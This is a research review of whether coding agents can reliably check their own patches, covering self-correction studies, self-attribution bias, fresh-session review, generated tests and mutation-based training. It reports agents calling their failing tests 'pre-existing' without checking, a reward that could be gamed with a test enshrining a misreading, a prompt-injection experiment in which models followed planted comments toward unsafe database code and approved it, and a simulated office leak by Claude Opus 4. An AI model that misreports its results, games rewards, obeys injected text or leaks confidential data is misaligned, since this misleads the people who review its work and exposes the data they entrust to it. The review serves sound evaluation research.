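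Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no convincing case in which a prompted model corrected its own answers on general tasks without outside help. They did find good evidence that models improve their answers when they receive reliable outside feedback. This makes the result of Mohsin and colleagues more surprising, since their agent could run code during the audit. Kamoi and colleagues considered it fair to use an interpreter for correction because there was no easy way to use one while producing the first answer. The likely difference is that a current agent already runs code while it writes the patch, so an audit with the same tools may give it no new source of information. The tools also return useful feedback only if the agent chooses a revealing test, and in Mohsin and colleagues' paper, a search that ran each test with and without the patch resolved 264 issues.

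Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks in which checking an answer is clearly easier than producing one. A model that lists politicians born in New York, for instance, can check each name separately. Dividing a patch into claims is meant to make code review more like this. It works for a claim such as "0 is accepted", which takes one calculation to check, but deciding whether a change breaks any caller can be as hard as writing the change.

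### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

A self-check can fail at three steps. In the discount patch from the previous section, the agent has to detect that something is wrong, perhaps by trying 0 and seeing an error. It then has to locate the fault in the lower bound of the condition. Finally, it has to repair the bound without breaking anything else. Restoring the old condition, for example, would make 0 work again but cause 100 to fail.

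Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting errors separately on reasoning problems. They collected 2,186 written solutions by Google's PaLM 2 model and labelled the first mistake in each, if there was one. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step, although the word reappeared in its final answer. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes occurred.

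The models were much less reliable. GPT-4, the best of the five, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) for only 52.9% of the solutions. The models also had difficulty detecting mistakes without having to locate them. Tyen and colleagues measured how well a model could tell solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones, using a score that combines precision and recall for both groups. Calling every solution wrong would have scored 78. GPT-4 beat that on only two of the five tasks when asked about each solution as a whole.

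Asking about each step separately helped GPT-4 locate mistakes, but across the models it also produced more false alarms on error-free solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra question gives a model another chance to report a mistake that isn't there. Asking a model to check a long list of claims about a patch could have the same effect.

Repair went better when the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. The model discarded the faulty step, generated a different one and continued from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of its right answers wrong. When the researchers chose the location at random, PaLM 2 corrected only 5% to 22% of its wrong answers. The model could often repair a mistake that it could not have found, but it still failed to correct most of its wrong answers even when given the location.

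Whether review helps overall also depends on how often the first answer is right. If *p* is the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that review repairs, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

new accuracy = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, *r* was 43.9% and *s* was 6.7%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The break-even accuracy is about 87%. The value of *s* is uncertain because it comes from only three spoiled answers out of 45. It may also understate the rate in ordinary self-review, because the researchers' labels protected every solution without a mistake from revision.

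The formula helps explain how a strong model can lose accuracy by checking itself. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 mathematics problems correctly at the first attempt, so review could fix at most nine answers but could make 191 wrong. As models improve, review has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers it could change, so it is more likely to lower accuracy unless the model also gets better at leaving correct answers alone.

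These studies used reasoning problems and models from 2023, so their percentages do not carry over to code. Their separation into steps still helps to interpret the audits of Qwen3-Coder-30B. Most audits of wrong patches made no change, which suggests that detection usually failed, because the prompt required the agent to fix any problem it found. The average of 1.10 locations suggests that the agent also failed to locate faults outside the original edit. A lack of repair skill explains less, since when Mohsin and colleagues gave the model eight different sets of working instructions, at least one of the eight attempts was correct for 305 issues. But identifying the correct patch required the hidden tests, and an agent has to make that judgement for itself.

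### Results with newer models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with two newer models, GPT-5 mini and MiniMax M2.5, in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*. Each model compared its patch with the issue and revised it up to three times, following the Self-Refine method. The researchers used two agent programs, the simple mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenHands. The last column gives the results of RETRACE, their own review method.

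| Agent program and model | No review | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini (500 issues) | 281 | 274 | 316 |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 (500 issues) | 379 | 370 | 397 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini (120 issues) | 45 | 64 | 68 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 (120 issues) | 75 | 77 | 84 |

On mini-SWE-agent, ordinary self-review again brought no gain, and the small losses could be noise because Li and colleagues ran each configuration once. On OpenHands, GPT-5 mini resolved 19 more of the 120 issues with self-review, a large improvement, but its starting point there was unusually low. With mini-SWE-agent and no review, the model resolved 60 of the same issues. Self-review may mostly have recovered work that the model had failed to finish properly in OpenHands.

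RETRACE did better than Self-Refine in all four comparisons, although the same model wrote and reviewed the patch. The two methods differ in what the model sees at each stage. In RETRACE's forward stage, the model receives the issue and the record of the agent's work, but not the patch, and reconstructs the reasoning that led to the intended repair. In the backward stage, it receives the patch and the surrounding context, but not the issue, and describes the problem that the patch appears to solve. It then compares that description with the real issue and labels them as the same, partly the same or different.

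For the discount patch, the backward stage might produce "100 should be valid and 0 should not", which conflicts with an issue that asks for 0 to 100 inclusive. An ordinary reviewer who has just read the issue may assume that the patch does what the issue asks, but a model that has not seen the issue must work out the patch's purpose from the code. When the descriptions differ, RETRACE has the model judge whether the reasoning or the implementation needs revision and write a repair plan for the agent.

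GPT-5 mini resolved 60 of 120 issues without either stage, 68 with the forward or backward stage alone, and 73 with the full method. These results are encouraging for structured self-review, but they count only resolved issues, not how often the comparison detected wrong patches or flagged correct ones. The method also depends on a clear issue, because the reconstructed problem is less likely to contradict a vague one.

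The evidence that written guidance alone helps is weaker. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write formal specifications for 31 programs in a language that gave familiar symbols new meanings, so a minus sign could stand for addition. Every agent received the complete rules for an acceptable answer. Some also received generic advice about planning and checking, and others also received procedures that experts had drawn from earlier failures. GPT-5.6 Luna produced 15 acceptable specifications with the rules alone, 15 with the generic advice and 19 with the experts' procedures. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced 17, 18 and 16. The researchers call these results mixed, and chance could explain all the differences between the experts' procedures and the alternatives. The experiment is only indirect evidence about audit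 prompts because the agents wrote specifications rather than reviewing patches.

On this evidence, telling a model to look again still does not reliably improve a patch, although a review that controls what the model sees may do so. GPT-5 mini and MiniMax M2.5 are lower-cost models, so their results do not show how much the strongest models of 2026 gain from reviewing their own patches.

A stronger model can find some faults when it looks for them. Zhai and colleagues prepared 12 pairs of small programs, each with a formal specification and a machine-checked proof, and deliberately gave one program in each pair a defect that the proof did not reveal. In one case, an added rule bypassed an incorrect piece of code and supplied the specified result directly. GPT-5.6 Sol's completed audits detected all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions. With so few cases, however, the true rates could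 be as low as 76%. An agent reviewing its own patch has a harder task than finding planted defects, because the misunderstanding that caused the error may still affect how it reads the issue.

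## Why do models judge their own work leniently, and does a fresh session help?

A model may pass its own faulty patch because it can't detect the fault. Or it may be able to detect such faults in other people's code but judge its own too leniently. A new session could remove that bias, but it can't fix an inability to detect the fault.

### The same patch in three positions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested for such a bias by keeping an action fixed and changing where it appears in the conversation. They used three formats:

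- **Same turn.** The model writes a patch and rates it within one response.
- **Previous turn.** The patch appears as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **New context.** A new conversation opens with a user's message that contains the patch and asks for a rating.

A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates its own action more favourably in the turn that produced it, or in a later turn of the same conversation, than in a new context. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them released in 2025. All ten showed the bias, though not every model showed it in every setting.

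In the main coding experiment, models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues in a single attempt and rated the patches' correctness on a ten-point scale. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common, and used the benchmark's tests to determine whether each patch was correct.

They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two passing patches have ratings of 9 and 7, and two failing patches have ratings of 8 and 3. The passing patch has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Ratings that carry no information give 0.5, and perfect separation gives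 1.

The AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the patch was the model's previous message, and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same turn. This means the ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a new context, 8 when the patch was in the previous message, and 11 in the same turn.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding one point to every rating would not change it. The fall in AUROC means that ratings of wrong patches rose more than ratings of correct ones. Ratings of correct patches may have had less room to rise, but either way the bias is largest on wrong patches, which a self-check is meant to catch.

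Another experiment tested judgements about security. The researchers planted code comments that appeared to be from a maintainer and encouraged unsafe practices, such as building database queries that an attacker could manipulate. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to change its behaviour. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted comment, then asked it whether to approve the change. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it was presented as the model's own work.

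In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 after it had leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling the model who wrote a patch made little difference to its ratings. When the researchers showed models insecure patches in a new context and changed only the stated author, each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another. The large shifts appeared when the model had written the patch earlier in the same conversation.

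Khullar and colleagues also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could write before it gave a security rating, and found no consistent change in the bias. They suggest that a model's earlier output acts like a commitment that biases its later judgement, but they did not identify the mechanism.

### Why tests on fixed examples overstate a self-reviewer

Inserting existing patches into a conversation as if the model had written them removes most of the bias that a developer needs to measure when testing how well a model reviews its own patches. A developer might use this method because the same collection of patches with known verdicts can be reused to check every model's ratings.

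In the self-attributed formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, but fell to 0.89 and 0.92 when GPT-5 rated its own patches. That comparison also changes the reviewing model, but across many pairs of models, Khullar and colleagues found the largest inflation where the model that rated a patch had also written it.

The error matters most when a developer uses the ratings to decide which patches to accept. If hardly any wrong patches in the test collection are rated 8 or higher, the developer might accept every patch with such a rating. But in use, the model rates its own wrong patches higher, so more of them reach 8 and the false acceptance rate is higher than in the test. A sound test has the model write new patches and rate them in the same conversation format as the finished product, and uses an oracle to determine which patches are correct.

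Tests with fixed examples can still reveal the bias. In a set of 200 computer-use scenarios, mostly about phishing and scams, ratings shifted even though the models had not produced the actions they rated. The experiments used short exchanges with simple prompts, so the size of the bias in a coding session that lasts several hours is unknown.

### Preferring one's own output

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own text above text by other models or people when human annotators consider them equally good. When the researchers used further training to change how well models recognised their own text, self-preference rose and fell with recognition.

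Self-preference can affect an agent that chooses between its own patch and another agent's, while self-attribution bias can affect an agent that rates a single patch. A new conversation should reduce self-attribution bias, but it may leave self-preference in place because the model can still recognise its own style.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own answer simply because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to isolate the cases in which a model favoured a wrong answer.

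Even then, the preference may have nothing to do with authorship. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that answered a question wrongly is often unsure which of two answers is right, and may pick its own by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured the vote again. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. When they applied this control to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

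Some of the apparent leniency in a self-check is uncertainty about a hard problem. A model that misunderstood an issue while writing a patch may misjudge any patch for that issue, including one it didn't write, and a fresh session would not change that.

### Mistakes that a model corrects only in the user's text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured whether models correct a mistake when nobody asks them to look for one. For each problem, it placed the same mistake either at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. For example, after a question about 1 + 1, a model that had "The answer is 3" in its own response stopped without correcting it, but when the user's message contained that sentence, the model replied that the answer is 2.

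Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's text ÷ accuracy after the same mistake in the user's text)

Across 14 openly available models that do not reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The blind spot is the relative drop in the rate of correct answers when a mistake is the model's own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the mistake was the user's but in only 28% when it was its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. A lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models could correct many of the same mistakes in a user's message.

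Tsui traces much of this blind spot to training examples. In the typical collection used to train models without a reasoning stage, the median example contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large collections of reasoning examples, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. When Tsui trained a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples with such corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% across the original models, without further training.

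Tsui also recorded the internal activity of two small models on both versions of the problems and calculated the average difference between the versions. When Tsui subtracted this difference while a model processed its own mistake, the model corrected more mistakes. This supports the idea that how a model treats an error depends partly on whose message contains it, although Tsui tested the intervention only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

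The 64.5% figure comes from mistakes that Tsui's experiment planted, so it doesn't measure how often models overlook their own. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. A model explicitly told to review might catch more, but the result gives little reason to expect that a change of speaker will expose most errors.

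Tsui found little or no blind spot in models that reason before answering, whereas Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models too. The results can both hold because the tasks differ. Tsui's models were partway through an answer and could still change it, while Khullar's had to rate work they had already finished.

### Cross-Context Review

Moving a patch to a new conversation puts it in the user's message, which should reduce both self-attribution bias and the blind spot. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh session also finds more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each artifact was given five planted errors, 150 in total. In one example, a function that counts business days excluded Sundays but not Saturdays.

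The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions. A program matched the reviewer's findings to the planted errors by line numbers and shared keywords. Precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that were found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The values are averages from the corrected second version of the paper.

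| Condition | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Self-review | Full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Subagent | Original request and artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Repeated self-review | Full conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons), so a user who has already had one review in the original session has some reason to run the next in a fresh one. The fresh session's 1.5-point lead over a single self-review in the original session could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

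The paper's first version claimed that a fresh session had an advantage over a single self-review. While reusing the data, Song found that in one self-review run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced them and excluded the run. That run had the lowest F1 of the three self-review runs, at 19.4%, and including it would make the fresh session's lead statistically significant. The remaining records also lack the model's raw output, so they are unverified.

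Chance variation between runs was large. The fresh session's F1 was 37.2% in the first run, and it ranked first only then. In the other two runs its F1 was 25.0% and 23.7%. Language may also have affected the scores. The artifacts were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh one. English may have helped the model reason, but the matching program compared keywords with a Korean answer key and may have missed valid findings written in English.

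All four conditions missed most of the errors. The highest recall was 28.3%, or about 1.4 of the five errors in each artifact. The fresh session found 40% of the errors Song classed as critical and self-review found 32%, but Song did not test this difference.

In a follow-up using the same artifacts, *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) instructed the fresh reviewer in Korean and improved the matching program. Recall rose to 52.9%, so one fresh review still missed nearly half of the planted errors. Song attributes the higher scores to the matching program, but the reviewer also listed 9.3 findings per artifact instead of 4.5, which a change in matching can't explain.

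The follow-up also tested whether more fresh reviews would help. Adding a second one, with no information from the first, raised recall to 62.0% but cut F1 from 37.6% to 26.3%. The second review added an average of 0.43 new correct findings and 4.47 false ones per artifact, or about ten false findings for each correct one. Song concludes that one round is best.

That conclusion depends on how much harm a missed error does. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a team that maintains payment software might accept ten false alarms to catch one more real fault. The scoring also penalized repeated findings, which are easy to merge. Without the duplicates, F1 is roughly 41% for one review and 35% for two, so one review still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

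### Why the two studies differ

Khullar and colleagues found that a new context made ratings much more accurate, while Song's Cross-Context Review found little difference between a fresh session and a single self-review. One likely reason is that Khullar's models judged patches containing mistakes they had made themselves, whereas Song's experiment used errors deliberately added to finished work, which did not follow from the reasoning in the original conversation. Self-attribution bias is weakest on material the model did not produce, so a fresh session may have had little bias to remove in Song's experiment.

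The reviewers also had different tasks. A model that rates work can be lenient by giving it an 8 instead of a 4. Song's reviewers had to list problems, and those in the original session listed more than those in a fresh one (5.6 per artifact against 4.5), so they were not withholding criticism. However, most of what they listed did not match a planted error.

So far, the evidence for a fresh session is stronger when the model must give a verdict than when it must find faults. Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle the question, in which reviewers list the naturally occurring faults in a model's patches both in the original session and in a fresh one.

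### A fresh session can still be overconfident

A new conversation leaves much of this leniency in place when models judge real failures on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes an average of 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent running on the same model then received the task and the patch, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could read the changed repository but not edit it.

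| Model | Patches that were correct | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated correct patches from wrong ones. Estimates made before any patch existed did at least as well, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although 100 tasks are too few to establish a difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent-looking patch reassures a reviewer and distracts it from the difficulty of the task.

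In another condition, the reviewer was told to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a patch was correct. One patch that failed, written for the website Open Library, added a missing identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer judged the addition sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer read further, found that later code would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

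The bug-finding instruction reduced the average estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by almost the same amount for correct and wrong patches, so the instruction didn't help the model distinguish between them. For the other two models, estimates fell further for wrong patches, and the AUROC rose to 0.57 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would achieve much of the same effect with less computation.

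A preference for their own work does not explain the models' overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average estimate of 74% and Gemini's patches 51%. But Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT's patches were correct more often across the full set of tasks.

This contrasts sharply with the AUROC of 0.99 in Khullar's new context. The difference may arise because SWE-bench Pro tasks are larger, and because the older SWE-bench problems have been public long enough that models may remember the fixes, but no experiment has compared the two set-ups directly. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is good evidence that a patch's position in the conversation affects judgement, but it gives little reason to expect that a reviewer in a new conversation will usually be right.

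### What should the fresh reviewer know?

Besides making a reviewer lenient, a conversation history can mislead it in other ways. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a long task in which GPT-6.1 Sol had to reproduce an existing program's behaviour. After about eight hours, its remaining notes listed one open item, the colouring of code in different languages. Over the next hour, the resumed session made 55 comparisons with the original program, and 52 of them concerned that item, which accounted for only one of the 173 failing tests. The session fixed none of those tests. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code compared 37 and 22 features in their first hour, against 6 for the resumed session, and began to pass more tests within half an hour. This was one run on one task. On two other tasks, the continued session kept improving, and a fresh start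 gave an early lead of only about half a point.

However, removing the history can also remove the requirements. A reviewer who sees only the discount code from the earlier example would find a condition that accepts percentages above 0 and up to 100, which is sensible because a 0% discount is no discount. The reviewer needs the issue to learn that 0 must be valid and that the agent had no permission to edit `format.py`.

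Song's results offer at most weak support for withholding the requirements from the reviewer. In Cross-Context Review, the reviewer that saw only the artifact had a higher F1 than the subagent that also saw the original request (28.6% against 23.8%), but the difference narrowly missed significance. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song also withheld the request from three reviewers from other companies. Their F1 changed by +2.2, +3.0 and −0.2 points, and Song did not test these changes for significance.

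But many of the planted errors can be spotted without seeing the request, such as a business-day calculator that counts Saturdays. These experiments therefore test how well a reviewer finds general faults, and provide little evidence about whether a reviewer can judge compliance with a particular requirement or edit scope without being told what it is.

A reviewer can be given the requirements without the author's reasoning. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a tool that the company GA technologies uses to check developers' changes. The tool starts several reviewers without the earlier conversation. One works from the code alone, another consults outside sources of knowledge, and another reads whichever of the project's written review rules seem relevant. The study does not test whether dividing the review this way finds more faults.

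A reviewer of a coding agent's work should receive the diff and the accepted premises, which are the exact text of the task, the surrounding code and recorded test results. The reviewer should not receive the agent's diagnosis or closing summary. Extra conversation can also distract reviewers from the work. In a pilot for *More Rounds, More Noise*, reviewers who received questions and answers about an artifact began to criticise the answers instead of the artifact, and telling them not to only partly helped.

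The fresh session still needs the user's later instructions as well as the first one, all in the user's own words. If the user agreed halfway through the original session that the agent could rename `money`, a reviewer with only the original issue will report the rename as a scope violation. An agent's paraphrase could also mislead the reviewer by turning "you can rename it if nothing else uses it" into "the user approved the rename".

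## What can running the code establish?

Running the code avoids the leniency of a model rating its own work, but a test shows only whether the code does what the test's author expected. An issue rarely comes with a test for the requested behaviour, so a coding agent often writes one itself.

### A test can repeat the patch's mistake

Suppose the agent that wrote the discount patch took the issue to mean "make 100 valid". It changed the condition to `0 < percent <= 100` and then wrote a test that applies a 100% discount. The test passes, although the function now rejects 0. The agent had no reason to test 0, because it did not realise the issue covered that value. The patch and the test come from the same reading of the issue, so the passing test is not evidence that the reading is right.

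*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches pass a generated test and are still wrong. Each model wrote a patch and, separately, a test for each of 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patch passed its generated test on 229 issues, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the figure was 58 of 176 (33.0%). The study did not separate tests that shared the patch's misreading of the issue from tests that were too weak.

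Revising a patch until it passed a generated test helped only a little. When Claude's patch failed the test, the researchers let the model revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. Another 22 patches then passed, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, and the net gain was five issues.

One of the issues concerned Django's admin pages, which displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test checked only the example in the issue. The revised patch passed it by converting the data to JSON, and showed the empty-value placeholder whenever the conversion failed. The hidden test includes a value that JSON can't represent and requires the page to show it anyway. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the general point that a test used in the repair can't also count as unseen validation.

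For newer agents on larger tasks, passing their own tests is also weak evidence that the code works. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend a software feature over several stages without learning whether earlier stages had worked. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

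Errors inherited from earlier stages lower both figures, but they do not explain why a passing self-test added so little. When the previous stage had succeeded, 70.2% of stages overall passed the hidden tests, compared with 71.3% of those that ended with a passing self-test. When the previous stage had failed, the rates were 22.6% and 24.5%.

More thorough tests gave only limited protection. A test can exercise the right feature and still expect the wrong result. Stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time when the agent's tests exercised every acceptance criterion, and 42.1% when they exercised only some. In 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though the agent had tested every criterion, its last test had passed and the preceding stage had not failed. Wang and colleagues checked 60 of these stages. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the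 code failed to meet.

Telling an agent to write more tests may therefore change little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. Across four models, the prompts changed the number of issues resolved by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files unless told to. With the encouraging prompt, it wrote them for almost every issue but still resolved 359 issues, the same number as before, because 27 newly resolved issues offset 27 that it no longer resolved. Agents in every condition could still run the project's existing tests or try out code without saving a test file, so the results do not show that running code is useless.

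Many of these files also rely on the model to judge the result. An assertion fails automatically if a condition is false, whereas a print statement only displays a value for the model to interpret. On the issues it resolved and wrote test files for, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 5 assertions and 20 such print statements. A model that judges whether printed output is right is again reviewing its own work, which can bias its judgment.

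Running the project's own tests is somewhat better evidence than running a script the agent wrote. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, 72% of its patches were correct, compared with 60% when it had run only its own script.

### Running the test with and without the patch

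A passing test is more informative if the same test fails without the patch. Mohsin and colleagues built a search procedure around this differential check. For each issue, the agent tries up to eight combinations of a place to edit and a way to repair the fault. It also writes a reproduction, a test meant to trigger the reported fault. The surrounding program runs the reproduction with and without the patch, then scores the patch. The examples below apply the scoring rules to the discount patch.

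| Score | Reverted code | Patched code | Other evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Test fails | Test passes | Existing tests pass, and the reproduction runs the changed lines | The test applies a 100% discount, and no existing test tries 0 |
| 1.0 | Test fails | Test passes | At least one of those two checks is missing | The same test, but an existing test tries 0 and now fails |
| 0.3 | No verdict | Test passes | None | The run on the reverted code times out |
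| 0 | Test passes | Test passes | None | The test applies a 50% discount |
| 0 | No usable result | No usable result | None | The test script can't start |

A score of 1.0 or more stops the search. If the reproduction passes on both versions, the search gives up on that location, on the assumption that the test never triggered the fault. In the 50% discount example, the condition in `pricing.py` is the right place to edit, but a weak test of it passes with and without the patch, so the search may abandon the correct location.

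The search resolved 264 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, while taking eight samples from the same model resolved 234 and used about twice as many agent steps. The search also directed where each attempt edited, so this comparison alone can't show how much the differential check contributed. A better comparison is with a version of the search that ran the reproduction only on the patched code. That version stopped early on more issues (118 instead of 102) but resolved only 237, presumably because it sometimes stopped at a wrong patch that passed the reproduction. Mohsin and colleagues give no margin of error for the 27-issue difference between the two versions.

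The faulty discount patch can still get the highest score. The reverted function raises an error for 100, so the agent's test fails. The patched function accepts 100, so the test runs the changed line and passes. If no existing test uses 0, the patch scores 1.2 and the search ends. The differential check shows that the patch changed what happens at 100, but it can't show whether the patch also changed what happens at 0. Because the check reverts the whole patch at once, it also can't show whether renaming `money` was needed.

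Even an existing test for 0 would not protect the shop. The test would fail, but the score would drop only to 1.0, which still stops the search. The scoring rule treats a failing existing test as a fault that predates the patch. This is sometimes right, because real projects often contain tests that already fail, but the program could check by running the test on the reverted code too. The test for 0 would pass there, which would show that the patch caused the failure.

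Agents make the same assumption on their own. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 367 stages ended with the agent's own test failing. The agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of them, but it had checked this by running the test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those cases.

### What surviving mutants reveal

Mutation testing compares the patch with many altered versions of the program, called mutants, rather than only with the old code as the differential check does. A tool or a model creates the mutants by making small deliberate changes to the program. A test detects a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A mutant that the test doesn't detect points to behaviour that the test doesn't check.

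For the discount patch, with its condition `0 < percent <= 100`, a test that applies only a 100% discount gives these results:

| Mutant's condition | Test result | Does the mutant satisfy the issue? |
|---|---|---|
| `0 < percent < 100` | Fails, so the test detects it | No, because it rejects 0 and 100 |
| `0 < percent <= 200` | Passes, so it survives | No, because it rejects 0 and accepts 150 |
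| `0 <= percent <= 100` | Passes, so it survives | Yes |

The second mutant shows that no test covers the upper limit. The third shows that no test covers 0, which is why the faulty patch passed. But the third mutant is also the correct program. If training rewarded the agent for rejecting every mutant, the agent could earn that reward by adding a test that requires a 0% discount to raise an error. That test would pass on the faulty patch, fail on the correct program and turn the agent's misreading into a requirement.

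Researchers who score tests this way therefore need to keep correct variants out of the set that a test should reject. Mohsin and colleagues run the hidden tests on each variant and discard any that pass. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, collects failed repair attempts by another system and keeps only those that are incorrect. A generated test succeeds if it rejects all of these patches and accepts the developers' fix. This filtering depends on the oracle being correct, so a correct variant that a faulty hidden test rejects would still be kept as incorrect.

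An agent working on a new issue has no hidden tests to filter with, but it can use a surviving mutant to check the patch against the issue. It looks for an input on which the patch and the mutant behave differently, then derives the correct result from the issue. For the third mutant, that input is 0. According to the issue, 0 is valid, so the mutant handles it correctly and the patch does not.

Mutants also expose tests that look specific but check almost nothing. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), the task was to test a function that processes email, and the mutant replaced the whole function with a single line returning 0. GPT-5.4 chose a scenario in which all messages had already been seen, and asserted that the function returned 0, made no calls and left both messages in place. The mutant satisfies all three assertions. The reference tests fail on the mutant because they use scenarios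 in which the mailbox has to change, such as deletions that reduce three messages to one.

### Training a model to write better tests

Mohsin and colleagues used mutants to train Qwen3-Coder-30B to write tests that tell correct patches from wrong ones. They first trained it on examples of earlier repair attempts. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In each attempt, the model writes a patch and a test for it. The training program makes eight variants of the patch, some by fixed rules, such as moving a boundary, and others with Claude Opus 4.8. It adds the model's other patches for the same issue and keeps only the variants and patches that fail the hidden tests. The reward for an attempt is

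*R* = 3.0*C* + 1.0*V* + 0.4*E* + 0.2*P*

*C* is 1 if the patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it does not. *E* and *P*, which range from 0 to 1, reward sensible edit locations and reproducing the fault before editing. *V* grades the test:

*V* = (wrong versions detected ÷ all wrong versions) + 0.5 if the test detects them all + *h*

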